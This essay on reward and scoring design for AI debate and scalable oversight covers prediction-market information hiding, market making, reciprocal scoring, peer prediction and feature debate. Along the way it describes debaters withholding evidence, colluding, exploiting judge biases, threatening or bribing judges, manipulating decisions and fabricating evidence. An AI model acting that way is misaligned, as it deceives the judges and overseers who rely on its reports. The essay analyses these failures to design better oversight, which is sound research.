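Speakers who get more than one turn may do better by hiding what they know. *Gaming Prediction Markets* (Chen, Dimitrov and colleagues, 2009) shows when this happens under the log version of Hanson's rule.

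Suppose a drug will win approval only if it is both effective and safe, and each has an independent 50% chance of being true. Alice knows whether the drug is effective, and Bob knows whether it is safe. The probability of approval starts at 25%, and they speak in the order Alice, Bob, Alice.

If Alice knows the drug is effective and says so, she moves the probability to 50% and expects to earn 0.21 bits. Bob then settles the question, leaving her nothing more to earn. Suppose she instead stays silent on her first turn, and Bob infers nothing from her silence. If the drug is safe, Bob moves the probability to 50%, and Alice then earns a full bit by moving it to 100%. If it is unsafe, Bob moves it to 0% and she earns nothing. So by waiting she expects to earn 0.5 bits instead of 0.21. If she knows the drug is ineffective, she also expects to earn more by waiting, 0.5 bits instead of 0.42.

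Alice gains by waiting because the two facts are worth more together than separately. Chen and colleagues describe the speakers' information in such cases as independent before the outcome is known but linked once it is, like votes in an election. They proved that immediate honesty is then not an equilibrium if anyone speaks more than once. Gao, Zhang and Chen (2013), in *What You Jointly Know Determines How You Act*, later found all the equilibria when the number of turns is fixed. Whoever has the later final turn reveals nothing until the other has finished, so each speaker tries to be last.

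The incentive reverses when the pieces of information are different signs of the same underlying fact. Chen and colleagues give the example of judging whether a factory used good materials, when each customer sees whether their own product broke. Given the quality of the materials, whether one product broke has no bearing on whether another did. Each report makes the next one less valuable, so everyone does best by speaking honestly at the first opportunity. *Informational Substitutes* (2017) proves more generally that all traders reveal their information immediately if each piece is always worth less once others are known.

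These predictions are about ideal reasoners, but they have some experimental support. According to Gao and colleagues, Jian and Sami (2010) ran such markets in a laboratory and confirmed the predictions when participants knew the order of trading in advance. Debates usually have a fixed order too.

How much this matters for AI debate depends on what the debaters know. Chen and colleagues note that if both have the same information, the game becomes a race to use it first, so nobody gains by waiting. Two copies of a model with the same documents have nearly the same information, although one may notice an argument the other misses. The danger is greater when the debaters search for evidence separately, or when an argument needs several premises that have little effect on their own.

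A simple defense is to give each debater only one paid turn, but then they can't reply. Chen and colleagues propose paying less for later improvements. In the drug approval example, if Alice's second turn paid only 40% as much, she would do better by revealing her information immediately than by waiting, whatever she knew. Chen and colleagues found that this discounting doesn't always eliminate bluffing, but it makes the probability converge quickly to the one supported by everyone's combined information.

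### Training models to state calibrated confidence

Researchers have already used proper scores to train single models. Damani and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model with a reward that combines correctness with the Brier score. They often removed some or all of the relevant paragraphs from the training questions, so the model had to recognize when its evidence was incomplete. The training also helped somewhat on six other sets of questions, where the average gap between the model's confidence and its accuracy was 0.21, compared with 0.40 before training and 0.46 after training on correctness alone. In a separate experiment on mathematics, the gap was 0.10 with the combined reward and 0.26 with correctness alone.

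Those questions had known answers. Forecasting is closer to the drug trial, because nobody can look up the result when the model answers. *Future-as-Label* (Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues, 2026) trained Qwen3-32B to predict real events using only information from before each event, and rewarded it with a proper score once the outcome was known. The model's Brier score improved by 27% and its calibration error fell by half. It also beat a model from the same family with seven times as many parameters.

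*Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) describes similar training on about 50,000 forecasting questions that call for a written answer. When the Brier score was the only reward, the model answered "Unknown" with almost no confidence about 40% of the time. Adding a reward for correct answers cut this to about 4% and made the model more accurate, without worsening its Brier score on the validation questions. The researchers used the Brier score alone for yes-or-no questions, which a model can't answer with "Unknown", and a debate about a fixed claim could also use it alone.

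In *AlphaBet* (2026), a model forecasts the same question on several dates and receives a Brier-based reward for each forecast. Debaters could also make a forecast after each round and be scored in the same way, which would reward them for changing their minds as soon as they heard a good argument.

Tan and colleagues point out that two recent training methods still use rewards that are not proper scores. One of them penalizes the absolute difference between the model's confidence and a smoothed measure of its accuracy.

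Even a proper reward can produce overconfidence if training goes on too long. *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (2025) warns that models trained on outcomes may drift toward 0% and 100% after many passes over the data, possibly because they memorize the answers. A model that has memorized how every training question turned out can get a perfect score by being certain, but that certainty doesn't help on new questions. Stopping training early is one way to limit this.

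### What an opponent would change

Adding an opponent and rewarding the model by the difference in their scores would not strengthen its incentive to state its true credence. Most of these projects already do something similar. They use GRPO, a training algorithm that rewards each sampled answer by how far it beats the average for the same question. In effect, the model competes against copies of itself under Kilgour and Gerchak's rule. A debate would add an exchange of arguments, which might reveal evidence that a single model would miss but would also let debaters mislead each other.

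An opponent could help in another way when a forecast affects what people do. Suppose a doctor will use a model's forecasts to choose between two treatments, one that works half the time and one that works a quarter of the time. If the forecasts are honest, the doctor picks the better treatment and the model's expected log score is −1 bit. If the model instead gives the better treatment only a 20% chance of working, the doctor picks the worse one. The worse treatment's result is easier to predict, so the model's expected score rises to about −0.81 bits. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) uses these probabilities, taken from work by Othman and Sandholm, to show how a proper score can reward manipulation.

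With two models and a zero-sum reward, a more predictable outcome raises both scores equally, so neither model gains from steering the doctor toward it. Hudson proves that the decision maker then picks the best option in every equilibrium, if the models know the true probabilities and the decision maker judges each option by the most favorable forecast for it. In small simulated experiments, models trained this way did not learn to manipulate the decision. The training also removed manipulation that models had already learned, faster and more thoroughly than taking away the reward for it did.

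Hudson's result would be harder to achieve if both models made the same mistakes. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) describes markets in which ten AI agents traded on 50 questions, mainly using a small model from Meta. The agents were either all correct or all wrong much more often than independent traders would have been. Two debaters with the same blind spot would report the same wrong probability and each receive zero, and neither could point out the error to the judge.

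## What can be scored when no outcome ever arrives?

All the payments above depend on knowing the outcome, and many questions never resolve. If a government requires face masks during a pandemic, nobody can observe how many people would have died without the rule. Other questions, such as how many people pandemics will kill in the next century, resolve too late to train anyone. The obvious substitute for the outcome is the judge's credence at the end of the debate.

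### Three ways to pay for the judge's credence

Suppose the judge ends with credence p in Alice's side and 1 − p in Bob's. The simplest score for each debater is the judge's credence in their side, so Alice gets p and Bob gets 1 − p. Another option gives Alice log p and Bob log(1 − p). A third uses the log-odds, so Alice gets log(p/(1 − p)) and Bob gets the negative of that.

All three rewards rise with the judge's credence in the debater's side, so none of them gives Alice a reason to stop once the judge reaches 70%, even if that is what the evidence supports. Only Bob's arguments for the other side can keep the judge at 70%, so the rewards must give the debaters opposing incentives.

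The two debaters' linear scores always add up to 1 and their log-odds scores to 0, so one debater's gain is the other's loss. With log scores, the total depends on the judge's probabilities. At 50/50 each debater scores −1 bit, for a total of −2. At 90/10 they score −0.15 and −3.32, for a total of about −3.5. If each debater has an even chance of winning the judge over to 90%, each expects about −1.74 bits, but both would score −1 if they left the judge at 50/50. Michael and colleagues used log scores for their human debaters. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) warns that debaters whose rewards are not zero-sum have an incentive to collaborate, possibly at the expense of accuracy. Under log scoring, they could collaborate by each holding back their best arguments.

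The payments also differ in how they treat risk. Suppose the judge is at 70% for Alice, and a debater could bring up a study that will move the judge to either 90% or 50%, with equal chances. In bits for the two logarithmic payments, the debaters expect:

| Payment | Alice, without the study | Alice, with the study | Bob, without the study | Bob, with the study |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Linear | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
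| Log | −0.51 | −0.58 | −1.74 | −2.16 |
| Log-odds | 1.22 | 1.58 | −1.22 | −1.58 |

Under the log payment, both debaters would rather not mention the study, although it would inform the judge. Under the log-odds payment, the debater who is ahead wants to gamble on mentioning it, while the one who is behind wants to avoid that gamble. Under the linear payment, both are indifferent to whether it is mentioned.

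The advantage of log-odds scoring is that independent pieces of evidence add up. A finding that is twice as likely if Alice is right as if she is wrong earns her one bit wherever the judge starts. Under linear scoring, it earns her 0.17 if the judge starts at 50% but only 0.05 if the judge starts at 90%. But log-odds scores have no upper limit. Moving a judge from 99% to 99.9% earns slightly more than moving one from 50% to 90%, and few people can reliably tell 99% from 99.9%, so linear scoring looks like the safer default.

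### The judge's mistakes become targets

Whichever reward rule the developers choose, a debater gains by changing the judge's mind. If the judge gives too much weight to moving stories about patients, the debater with the better story gains by telling it. The opponent can warn the judge, but the debater still gains from any bias that remains after the warning. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* compares such weaknesses to bugs in the judge. It adds that debaters might try bribes or threats, which can work if the judge believes them, even if the debater could never carry them out.

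Asking debaters for probabilities doesn't solve the problem of scoring without an outcome. Suppose each report earns its expected log score, calculated as if the judge's final credence were the true probability. A debater then does best by reporting the credence they expect the judge to end up with, even if they believe something else. *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes* (Srinivasan, Karger and Chen, 2023) identifies two incentives this creates. If the judge won't hear the debater's information, the debater should shade the report toward what the judge already thinks. If the judge will hear it, the debater gains by making the judge more certain. A debater who agrees with the judge on 70% scores −0.88 bits, while one who agrees on 95% scores −0.29 bits.

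Srinivasan and colleagues' remedy is to score each report against a better-informed one. People report probabilities in turn, each seeing the earlier reports, and after every report the market closes with a fixed probability. Payments follow Hanson's rule, with the last report standing in for the outcome, except that the last few people get a flat fee. If enough independent information arrives after a misleading report, its influence on the last report fades, and they prove that honest reporting is then an equilibrium.

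The proof assumes that everyone starts with the same prior beliefs, reasons perfectly, and has information that is independent of everyone else's, given the truth. A judge who knows only what two debaters have said has no independent information with which to correct them. Developers could partly address this by passing the debate to later judges who do their own research.

### Should the judge just be honest?

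In 2020 the alignment researcher Abram Demski argued that even a judge who always reports an honest credence would train debaters badly.

Early in training, both debaters argue poorly, so catching the opponent in a lie may tell the judge little about which answer is right. An honest judge's credence then barely moves, and the debater who caught the lie gets almost no reward. The debaters therefore get little feedback for small improvements.

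Demski illustrates what goes wrong later with a debate about the sum of a long list, where the judge can add only two numbers at a time. The debaters are supposed to settle it by repeatedly halving the list, as in the prime-counting example. If the judge distrusts them, the many unverified claims and few checkable additions aren't enough to establish the total. But a judge who has learned that the first speaker is usually right will believe that speaker's total without any support. The first speaker's best strategy is then to explain nothing, because any explanation gives the opponent something to attack.

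Paul Christiano, a co-author of the original debate proposal, proposed a different policy for the judge in reply. When no time remains, the judge gives a best guess. When there is time for N more steps and nobody has challenged a statement, the judge assumes its author could have defended it in a debate of N steps. If someone challenges a statement, the debaters argue only about that statement, and the judge decides the whole debate on it. Under this policy, a debater who breaks the sum into defensible parts beats one who refuses to.

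Christiano said that how much a judge may infer from a claim's ability to survive N steps is "basically the open research question". He also acknowledged that the assumption is false early in training, when debaters can't yet defend or attack claims well. In a very short debate about something the judge can't establish directly, he would prefer the answer "I don't know but I suspect X" to "definitely X", and the doubt would carry up to the larger question.

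Another alignment researcher, Vanessa Kosoy, defended honest judging. She suggested training the system on human debates first to make up for the sparse feedback. She also suggested assigning the sides in advance, so the judge has no reason to trust the first speaker more. Demski agreed that assigned sides would greatly reduce his concerns. But when the answer to a question is a probability of 70%, assigned sides again force both debaters to overclaim.

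### Market making

In Evan Hubinger's proposal, *AI safety via market making*, one model, the market maker, predicts what a human judge will think about a question at the end of the process. A second model, the trader, writes an argument intended to move the judge as far as possible from that prediction. The market maker reads the argument and predicts again, and the two models repeat this until the predictions settle. The developers then keep the market maker and discard the trader.

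In the drug trial, the market maker might start with a prediction of 90%. The trader can move the prediction furthest by describing similar drugs that failed, which lowers it to 55%. The biggest possible move is now upward, so the trader explains why some of those failures don't apply. If the prediction settles at 70%, no remaining argument would change the person's mind much.

Market making suits uncertain questions better than a debate with assigned sides, because the trader can argue in either direction and the process can end at any probability. In Hubinger's simplest version, the market maker gives the probability that the person will answer "yes". Someone who had settled on 70% might answer "yes" every time, so the person would need to state a credence instead.

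The trader must also be myopic, caring only about the effect of its current argument. A trader that planned ahead could reveal its information in small pieces to collect more rewards. It could also mislead the person into moving from 50% to 90%, then expose its own trick to bring them back to 50%, and be rewarded for both moves. Hanson's market scoring rule would give no net reward for the two moves.

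In the discussion of the proposal, the AI researcher Rohin Shah objected that the person in market making has to reach the right answer from the arguments they have read. In debate, the judge only has to decide which of two arguments is better. Adding up N numbers takes on the order of log N steps in debate, but about N in market making. Hubinger answered that the trader could cite the market maker's own predictions for each half of the list, so the person would need to check only one addition. Shah replied that this can be circular. The market maker's answer that 2 + 5 = 8 could support 8 − 5 = 2, which then supports 2 + 5 = 8. In debate, an opponent can point out the circle if it is short enough.

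In another of Shah's examples, a person wants to know how many of a large number of coins landed heads. The person can look at only one coin at a time and counts each unseen coin as half a head, so every coin the trader reveals moves the estimate by half a head. If the trader always revealed everything, the market maker would learn to predict the final count immediately, and the trader would earn nothing. By revealing coins at random, the trader stays unpredictable to the market maker and continues to earn. Hubinger replied that a properly myopic trader wouldn't consider how its habits affect the market maker. Shah doubted that the training scheme would converge on the truth.

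Another objection is that there may be an argument against every possible answer, in which case the predictions never settle. They may also settle for a bad reason, for example because the first argument persuaded the person to stop reading. Some questions also take far longer to think through than any question in training. One commenter imagined asking an educated person in 1690 whether liberal democracy is a good idea, and noted that people still haven't finished thinking about it.

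In *From Competition to Coordination*, Gho, Muppavarapu and colleagues (2025) tried market making with language models in place of the person. The same model played both market maker and trader for up to ten rounds, and they compared its final judgment with its first. Across five sets of questions, models in the Qwen3 family gained 6 to 10 percentage points of accuracy on average. OpenAI's models gained less than 3 points on four sets and lost 1 point on the fifth, and some individual models got worse on most of the sets.

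We can learn little about uncertain facts from these results, because every question had a right answer in an answer key. Gho and colleagues also didn't test deliberately deceptive traders. They treated a prediction as settled once the last three values fell within 0.2 of each other, so a model moving between 60% and 80% would count as settled.

### Other forecasters as the answer key

Reciprocal scoring replaces the outcome with other people's forecasts. Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021), in *Reciprocal Scoring*, propose recruiting forecasters with strong records, dividing them into two teams, and paying each forecaster for predicting the other team's median forecast. A forecaster who expects the other team to research the question carefully can best predict its answer by doing the same.

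If forecasters are rewarded for agreeing with each other, any answer will do as long as they all expect it. In one example, three forecasters win a prize only if they give the same estimate of pandemic deaths over the next century. They could all do serious modelling and say 500 million, but they could also all say zero without doing any modelling. If everyone knows that at least one forecaster will do the work properly, and expects careful work to lead to the same answer, only the careful answer remains an equilibrium.

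Private evidence causes a similar problem. A forecaster who finds an obscure foreign-language article has an incentive to ignore it if the other team won't have seen it. Karger and colleagues recommend large teams that share information freely. If each of 50 people has an independent 10% chance of finding the article, the chance that they all miss it is only 0.5%. Forecasters might also copy a bias they expect the other team to have, or coordinate their answers with a friend on that team.

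In a test of the method, 1,284 people forecast ten quantities that would be known within a month, such as COVID-19 cases and oil prices. One group competed for a prize based on accuracy, another competed for a prize based on closeness to a panel of expert forecasters, and a third was entered in a random prize draw. On the main measure, the first two groups were almost equally accurate (median standardized errors of −0.53 and −0.52, where lower is better), and both were more accurate than the third (−0.34). On a measure that used the forecasters' full range of estimates, the group rewarded for accuracy did slightly better.

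That is encouraging, but the participants knew they were predicting experts with excellent records, which made a lazy shared answer less likely. In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock propose using the method for long-range risks, where nobody has a comparable record. In AI debate, two panels of judges could each read a different debate on the same question and predict the other panel's median. If both panels were copies of one model, they would agree on that model's mistakes as readily as on the truth.

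### Peer prediction

Peer prediction rewards an answer for helping someone predict other participants' answers, not for matching them. *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (Qiu, Carroll and Allen, 2026) applied this to language models. A small model, called the expert, estimates how likely one participant is to give a certain answer, then reads a second participant's answer and estimates again. The second participant's reward is the logarithm of the ratio of the new estimate to the old one. If the estimate for the first participant's actual answer rises from 50% to 70%, the reward is about 0.49 bits.

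Peer prediction assumes that honest participants are all describing the same world, so their answers carry information about each other. To test it, Qiu and colleagues trained a Llama model with 8 billion parameters on 50,000 deceptive answers, then retrained it to prefer answers that scored well under peer prediction. This recovered most of the lost accuracy, even though the expert had only 135 million parameters. Asking a 7-billion-parameter model to judge the answers directly worked less well. They took the questions from standard tests and hid the known answers during training, so the experiment shows recovery of known facts but not of calibrated probabilities.

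The main theorem assumes that everyone has the same prior beliefs, though a second theorem relaxes this for large and varied groups. Both theorems concern a single participant who lies while the rest are honest. If several participants tell the same lie, their reports predict one another very well.

*Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth* (Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown, 2016) shows how easily graders could coordinate without any explicit agreement. Students grading each other's essays could all base their grades on length or grammar, which are quick to check. If the organizer doesn't know in advance how the students' impressions are related, no payment based only on their grades can guarantee that honest grading is the equilibrium they all like best. Models trained on similar text share many habits they could coordinate on, including common misconceptions.

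### Paying for a few real answers

Some questions that normally go unresolved could be resolved, but doing so would be expensive. A city could run a randomized trial of a policing policy, or a company could pay a team of experts to spend a month on a technical question. Developers could do this for a random 5% of questions, reward debaters by the Brier score on those, and give a flat reward on the rest. Multiplying the scored rewards by 20 would keep the average incentive the same as if every question were resolved, although individual rewards would vary much more.

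For peer grading, Gao and colleagues found that such random checks work better without peer prediction. A student earns more for agreeing with a teaching assistant's grade if the essay has one, and gets a fixed reward if it doesn't. Honest grading can then be each student's best strategy whatever the others do. This takes fewer checks than also using peer prediction on the unchecked essays. *Spot Check Equivalence* (2024) compares the two approaches by rating peer-prediction schemes on a scale from 0 (no better than assigning rewards at random) to 1 (as good as checking every task).

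The checks have to be unbiased, and the debaters must not be able to guess which questions will be checked. The second condition is hard to meet because some questions can't be checked at all. For example, no experiment can now show how many people would have died in 2020 under a different mask policy. A model that can identify such questions could answer all the others honestly and still mislead the judge on these.

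### When the judge is wrong in a pattern

Judges' random mistakes should average out over many debates, but training will teach the debaters to exploit systematic ones. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, suggest comparing human judgments with known answers in fields such as mathematics, but acknowledge that the results may not carry over to questions whose answers nobody can verify. Developers can check judgments on those questions for known biases, but may miss unknown ones.

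Irving (2025), in *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, assumes that the human judge is wrong on at most a small fraction ε of questions, and that nobody knows which ones. Bob, who is trying to refute Alice, may replace the human's answers with his own on any set of questions that makes up at most a fraction ε of the total. If ε is 1% and Alice's whole case depends on one human answer, Bob can overrule that answer and win. Alice can win only with an argument that holds up whichever set Bob chooses, for example because several separate lines of evidence support it.

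Bob's set could be too large to write down. Irving suggests saving a copy of Bob before the debate and asking the copy, one question at a time, whether it would reject the human's answer. Sampling questions at random would show whether it rejects too many answers. But the copy would have to work out its strategy in advance, which could be very hard.

The assumption that the judge is right about nearly all questions also depends on which questions are included. A judge may be right about 99% of the questions people ordinarily ask, while trained debaters steer toward the other 1%. Developers can see which questions their debaters raise, but they would still have to assume that the judge is right about nearly all of those.

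When the answers are credences, a limit on the fraction of wrong answers doesn't describe the problem, because a judge who is ten points overconfident about everything makes an error on every question. A limit on the size of the errors would be needed as well.

Wei Dai, a longtime writer on AI alignment, asked how anyone could test a value of ε by experiment when many of the questions have no known answers. He also worried that if Bob sees the main question before choosing his set, the relevant questions may be such a tiny fraction of all questions that Bob can overrule the human answer to every one of them.

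Irving offered two ways to set ε. If more time and expertise produce more accurate answers, developers could compare the judge's usual answers with those of a larger team with more resources. This requires knowing which questions to sample, and it can't reveal mistakes that the larger team shares. Otherwise, they could raise ε until the system stops making progress on useful work, then lower it slightly. He conceded that this "isn't amazing", because it sets ε by how much error the method can tolerate and still be useful, and the judge may make more errors than that.

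## Does the honest side keep an advantage when evidence only shifts the odds?

Even an unbiased judge will sometimes favor the wrong side when the evidence is uncertain. A good argument might move such a judge from 50% to 70% confidence in one side, and the other side will still turn out to be right three times in ten. Debate is supposed to encourage honesty because the truth is easier to defend than a falsehood. When the evidence only shifts the odds, that advantage is smaller, and it also depends on which evidence the debaters present.

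### How big is the true side's edge?

Suppose Alice argues in many debates that a drug will succeed, and Bob argues that it will fail. The judge gives Alice's side a probability of π before each debate and p afterward. The judge is calibrated both times, so the average of p is π.

To find the judge's average credence in Alice's side when it is true, we weight each debate by its chance p of being one of those cases. This gives E[p²]/π, where E means the average over all debates. Since E[p²] = Var(p) + π², the averages are

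π + Var(p)/π when Alice's side is true, and

π − Var(p)/(1 − π) when it is false.

So Alice's side gets, on average, Var(p)/(π(1 − π)) more credence when it is true than when it is false. If the judge starts at 50%, this is also the average gap in credence between the true side and the false side.

Suppose the judge starts at 50% and ends at 30% or 70% equally often. The variance is 0.04, so the gap is 0.04/0.25 = 0.16. The true side gets 0.58 on average and the false side gets 0.42. If the debates only move the judge to 45% or 55%, the averages are 0.505 and 0.495. If the debates are independent, the true side's expected lead over one half reaches two standard errors after about 21 debates in the first case and about 400 in the second.

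For a calibrated judge, Var(p) is the resolution term in Murphy's decomposition of the Brier score, and π(1 − π) is the uncertainty term. The true side's edge is therefore the share of the original uncertainty that the debate removes.

If developers reward debaters according to the judge's credence in their side, a debater free to choose a side would choose the one the evidence supports, even though that side may turn out to be false.

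The calculation assumes the judge is calibrated. But debaters choose what the judge hears, and a judge who was calibrated with one pair of debaters may be miscalibrated with a pair that is better at picking misleading facts. To see whether the honest side keeps its advantage, we need to model how debaters choose their evidence.

### Feature debate

In *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, Vojtěch Kovařík and Ryan Carey built a simple model of debate called feature debate. It represents the world as a long list of features, each with a value between 0 and 1. Each question is about a number that depends on the features, such as the probability of an event given all of them. In the drug example, the features would be facts such as study results, and the correct answer would be 70%, the probability that the evidence supports.

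Both debaters know every feature. They state their answers at the same time, then take turns revealing one feature each for N rounds. The model excludes lies about features because an opponent could point them out and the judge could check and penalize them. The judge knows in advance how likely each combination of features is and updates correctly on each feature revealed, but can consider only 2N features.

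Alice's payoff is the distance between Bob's answer and the judge's final estimate, minus the distance between her own answer and that estimate. If Alice says 70%, Bob says 90% and the judge's final estimate is 60%, Alice gains 0.2 and Bob loses 0.2.

Neither debater has to defend an extreme answer, which is an improvement on assigned sides. But a debater's best answer is the probability the judge will settle on when both sides argue as well as they can. Honesty is therefore the best strategy only if that probability matches the one supported by all the evidence. The match is certain when N, the number of features each debater can reveal, is at least the number of relevant features, because either debater can then reveal all of them alone. In a shorter debate, it depends on the question.

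### When evidence adds up

The model works relatively well when the pieces of evidence are independent given the true answer. Each piece then has a likelihood ratio, which is how many times more likely we are to see it if the claim is true than if it is false. The judge multiplies the odds by this ratio, or equivalently adds its logarithm to the log-odds. The order doesn't matter, so each debater presents their strongest remaining piece of evidence.

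Suppose the judge starts at even odds. Three pieces of evidence favor the drug, with likelihood ratios of 4, 2 and 2. Two count against it by factors of 3 and 1.5.

| Rounds | Items shown for | Items shown against | Odds of success | Judge's credence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 4 | 3 | 1.33 | 57% |
| 2 | 4, 2 | 3, 1.5 | 1.78 | 64% |
| 3 | 4, 2, 2 | 3, 1.5 | 3.56 | 78% |

In the third round, Bob reveals something irrelevant because he has nothing else left to reveal. The evidence supports 78%, but in a one-round debate, a debater who honestly says 78% loses about 0.21 to an opponent who says 57%, and the judge ends at 57%.

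Kovařík and Carey show that the judge's error, in log-odds, is the strength of the evidence not yet presented on one side minus that on the other. If the two are equal, even a short debate gives the right answer. The error is largest when one side's case consists of many weak items. Suppose one strong item lowers the odds that the drug succeeds by a factor of 4, while twenty small studies each raise them by a factor of 1.2. All the evidence together supports a 91% chance of success, but the judge's estimate is 30% after three rounds and only 61% after ten.

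A judge can sometimes tell how far off the result might be. If the debaters play their strongest items first, nothing they have left can be stronger than what they last played. In the five-item example, a judge who knows there are only five items can work out after two rounds that the remaining item changes the odds by at most a factor of 2, so the full evidence must support a credence between 47% and 78%. After one round, the same method gives 2% to 99%. The judge could report this range along with the credence, so that nobody mistakes a short debate for a thorough one.

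Kovařík and Carey also consider arguments that each reveal one binary digit of a feature. If each feature can matter at most half as much as the one before, the error shrinks steadily even though the debate never covers everything. For a question whose answer can vary by at most 1, they bound the error at 1/8 after nine rounds and 1/16 after sixteen. But the bound requires knowing in advance which features matter most, and for many real questions that is part of the dispute.

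### Questions that defeat the honest debater

Some claims are much harder to prove than to doubt. Suppose a drug is safe only if ten manufacturing steps all went right, and each had an independent 50% chance of going wrong. In fact all ten went right. Alice has to show all ten, while Bob can use his turns on irrelevant details. After five rounds Alice has shown five steps, and the judge's credence in safety is only 1 in 32, about 3%, so the winning answer is 3% although the correct one is 100%. If one step had gone wrong, Bob could have proved the drug unsafe in a single turn.

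On other questions, learning only some of the facts doesn't help the judge. Suppose ten clerks pass along a yes-or-no instruction, and each has a 50% chance of reversing it. The final instruction matches the original if the number of reversals is even. Learning what nine clerks did leaves the judge at 50%, because the tenth is as likely to reverse the instruction as not. Unless one debater has enough turns to cover all ten clerks, the best answer for both debaters is 50%.

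Now suppose each clerk had only a 1% chance of reversing the instruction, but all ten reversed it. Each time a debater reveals another reversal, the judge thinks it is probably the last. The judge therefore swings from more than 90% confidence in one answer to more than 90% confidence in the other, so whoever speaks last can decide the result.

A debater can also stall. Suppose Bob reveals that the laboratory that ran the early study had lost its license. Alice knows that the laboratory regained its license before the study began, but she has to use a turn to say so. If Bob raises several such objections, the judge may run out of patience before Alice gets to her own case. Kovařík and Carey describe a worse version in which one misleading argument takes many turns to answer.

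One way to check for problems is to rerun the debate with the speaking order reversed. Suppose the judge ends at 40% when Bob speaks last and at 80% when Alice does. Whatever the correct answer is, at least one of these results is off by 20 points or more. In feature debate, any answer between 40% and 80% would then be an equally good strategy, so debaters would have no incentive to pick the honest one. Kovařík and Carey suggest treating a large advantage for the last speaker as a sign that the debate is probably far from tracking the truth.

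A small advantage is much less informative. In the one-round drug debate, the judge ends at 57% in either order, although the evidence supports 78%. The order also makes no difference in the manufacturing example, where the judge is wrong by 97 points.

### Judges who notice what is missing

The judge in feature debate treats each revealed feature as if nobody had selected it. A shrewder judge could also learn from which features the debaters choose to reveal. If Bob's second feature is weak, the judge can infer that he has nothing stronger left, and if he then changes the subject, that he has probably run out of features that help his case.

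Milgrom and Roberts (1985), in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, found that a sophisticated and well-informed decision maker may not need competition between the parties who have a stake in the decision. Suppose a drug company holds a study result that it can show or hide, but can't fake. A judge who knows that the study exists, and that the company wants approval, can assume that a hidden result is as bad as possible, so a company with any better result gains by showing it. When the decision maker is less sophisticated or less informed, competition isn't generally enough. But if the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed, the decision maker needs less knowledge and less sophistication.

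In *Competition in Persuasion*, Gentzkow and Kamenica (2011) summarize that full disclosure is the only equilibrium if, whatever the truth is, some party wants it known. They call such conditions on preferences restrictive, but a zero-sum debate can be designed to satisfy them. Alice gains by revealing all the evidence if the judge's credence is below what the evidence supports, and Bob gains by doing so if the credence is above it. In the five-item example, with enough time, Alice can show everything and bring even a naive judge to 78%.

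The honest side's advantage depends on both debaters having the same evidence. If Bob is arguing against a drug and only he knows about a study that favors it, he has no reason to mention the study and Alice can't. The judge has to notice that something is missing, which requires some idea of what Bob might know. *Statistical Evidence and the Problem of Robust Litigation* (Bull and Watson, 2017) models a jury that learns from both the evidence and a litigant's decision to disclose it.

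Froeb and Kobayashi (1996) reach a more optimistic result in *Naive, Biased, Yet Bayesian*. In their model of a civil trial, each side pays to produce statistical evidence and presents only some of it. The jury starts out biased and treats what it sees as a random sample. It still reaches the decision it would have reached with full information, as long as both sides choose to produce evidence.

We can't always rely on this when the judge has to report a probability. With a fixed set of evidence, a wrong starting point still affects the final probability. If the judge in the five-item example started at 20% instead of 50%, seeing all five items would bring them to 47% instead of 78%. A jury also needs only the right verdict, which it can reach at 57% as easily as at 78%.

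In a 1998 model, Hyun Song Shin compared two opposed advocates with a neutral investigator. As Gentzkow and Kamenica describe it, the advocates always give the decision maker more information than the investigator would. But each advocate has an independent piece of evidence, while the investigator has only one piece. Two copies of the same AI model that read the same documents don't have that advantage, so Shin's result gives less reason to prefer them to a single neutral adviser.

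All these models assume that debaters can't fake evidence. *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?* (Chen, Niu and colleagues, 2025) drops this assumption. The judge still adds up log-likelihood ratios, but the debaters can say anything without penalty. There is then always an equilibrium in which their messages are unrelated to the truth and the judge learns nothing. This is a worst case, and the paper notes that other researchers have found competitive debates informative. Still, when the team had language models debate whether another model's response contained a mistake, the competing debaters often made up evidence or overstated their claims.

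The paper's alternative, which asks the debaters to supply missing evidence and concede good points, did better than competitive debate in the team's tests. But the proof of its advantage assumes that the debaters' goal is to inform the judge, and developers would still need a reward that gives the debaters that goal.

### Looking for new evidence

Debaters may also have to decide whether to look for evidence before they know which side it will help. In *Bayesian persuasion with multiple senders and rich signal spaces* (2016), Gentzkow and Kamenica give the example of a criminal trial in which the judge thinks the defendant has a 30% chance of being guilty and will convict if that chance reaches 50%.

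If only the prosecutor can investigate, the best strategy is to choose a test that incriminates every guilty defendant and three in seven innocent ones. An incriminating result raises the judge's probability of guilt to exactly 50%. The judge convicts 60% of defendants, and half of those convicted are innocent. If only the defense can investigate, it gathers nothing and the judge acquits everyone. When both can investigate freely, the only equilibrium reveals the truth about every defendant. Either lawyer can always reveal everything, and one lawyer's gain is the other's loss, so neither will accept a result worse for their side than full disclosure.

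The result fails if the payoff is linear in the judge's credence, because both debaters are then indifferent to new evidence. Any amount of investigation, including none, is therefore an equilibrium.

Rewarding debaters only for a win avoids the straight-line payoff, but it may not reveal the probability. *Competing Persuaders in Zero-Sum Games* (Ravindran and Cui, 2020) shows that when a judge picks from a fixed list of verdicts, competition generally reveals enough to pick the best one. It reveals everything only if each possible state of the world calls for a different verdict. Suppose the full evidence will support either a 55% or a 90% chance that a drug succeeds. The best verdict is "succeed" in both cases, so neither debater gains by finding out which it is.

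Under log-odds payment, one of the debaters would gain by revealing whether the evidence supports 55% or 90%, so in this model the debaters would reveal it. If the developers are worried that log-odds scores have no upper limit, they could instead pay Alice (2p − 1)³ and Bob the negative of that, which is also zero-sum and curved but stays between −1 and 1.

In Gentzkow and Kamenica's proof, each side can choose any investigation at no cost, including one whose errors match the other side's. Ravindran and Cui show that competition still works if the two investigations are independent. A version of their result holds even if each side has only one kind of test, such as a clinical trial, and chooses only how many times to repeat it. But if the available tests are very limited, adding an opponent can reduce what the judge learns.

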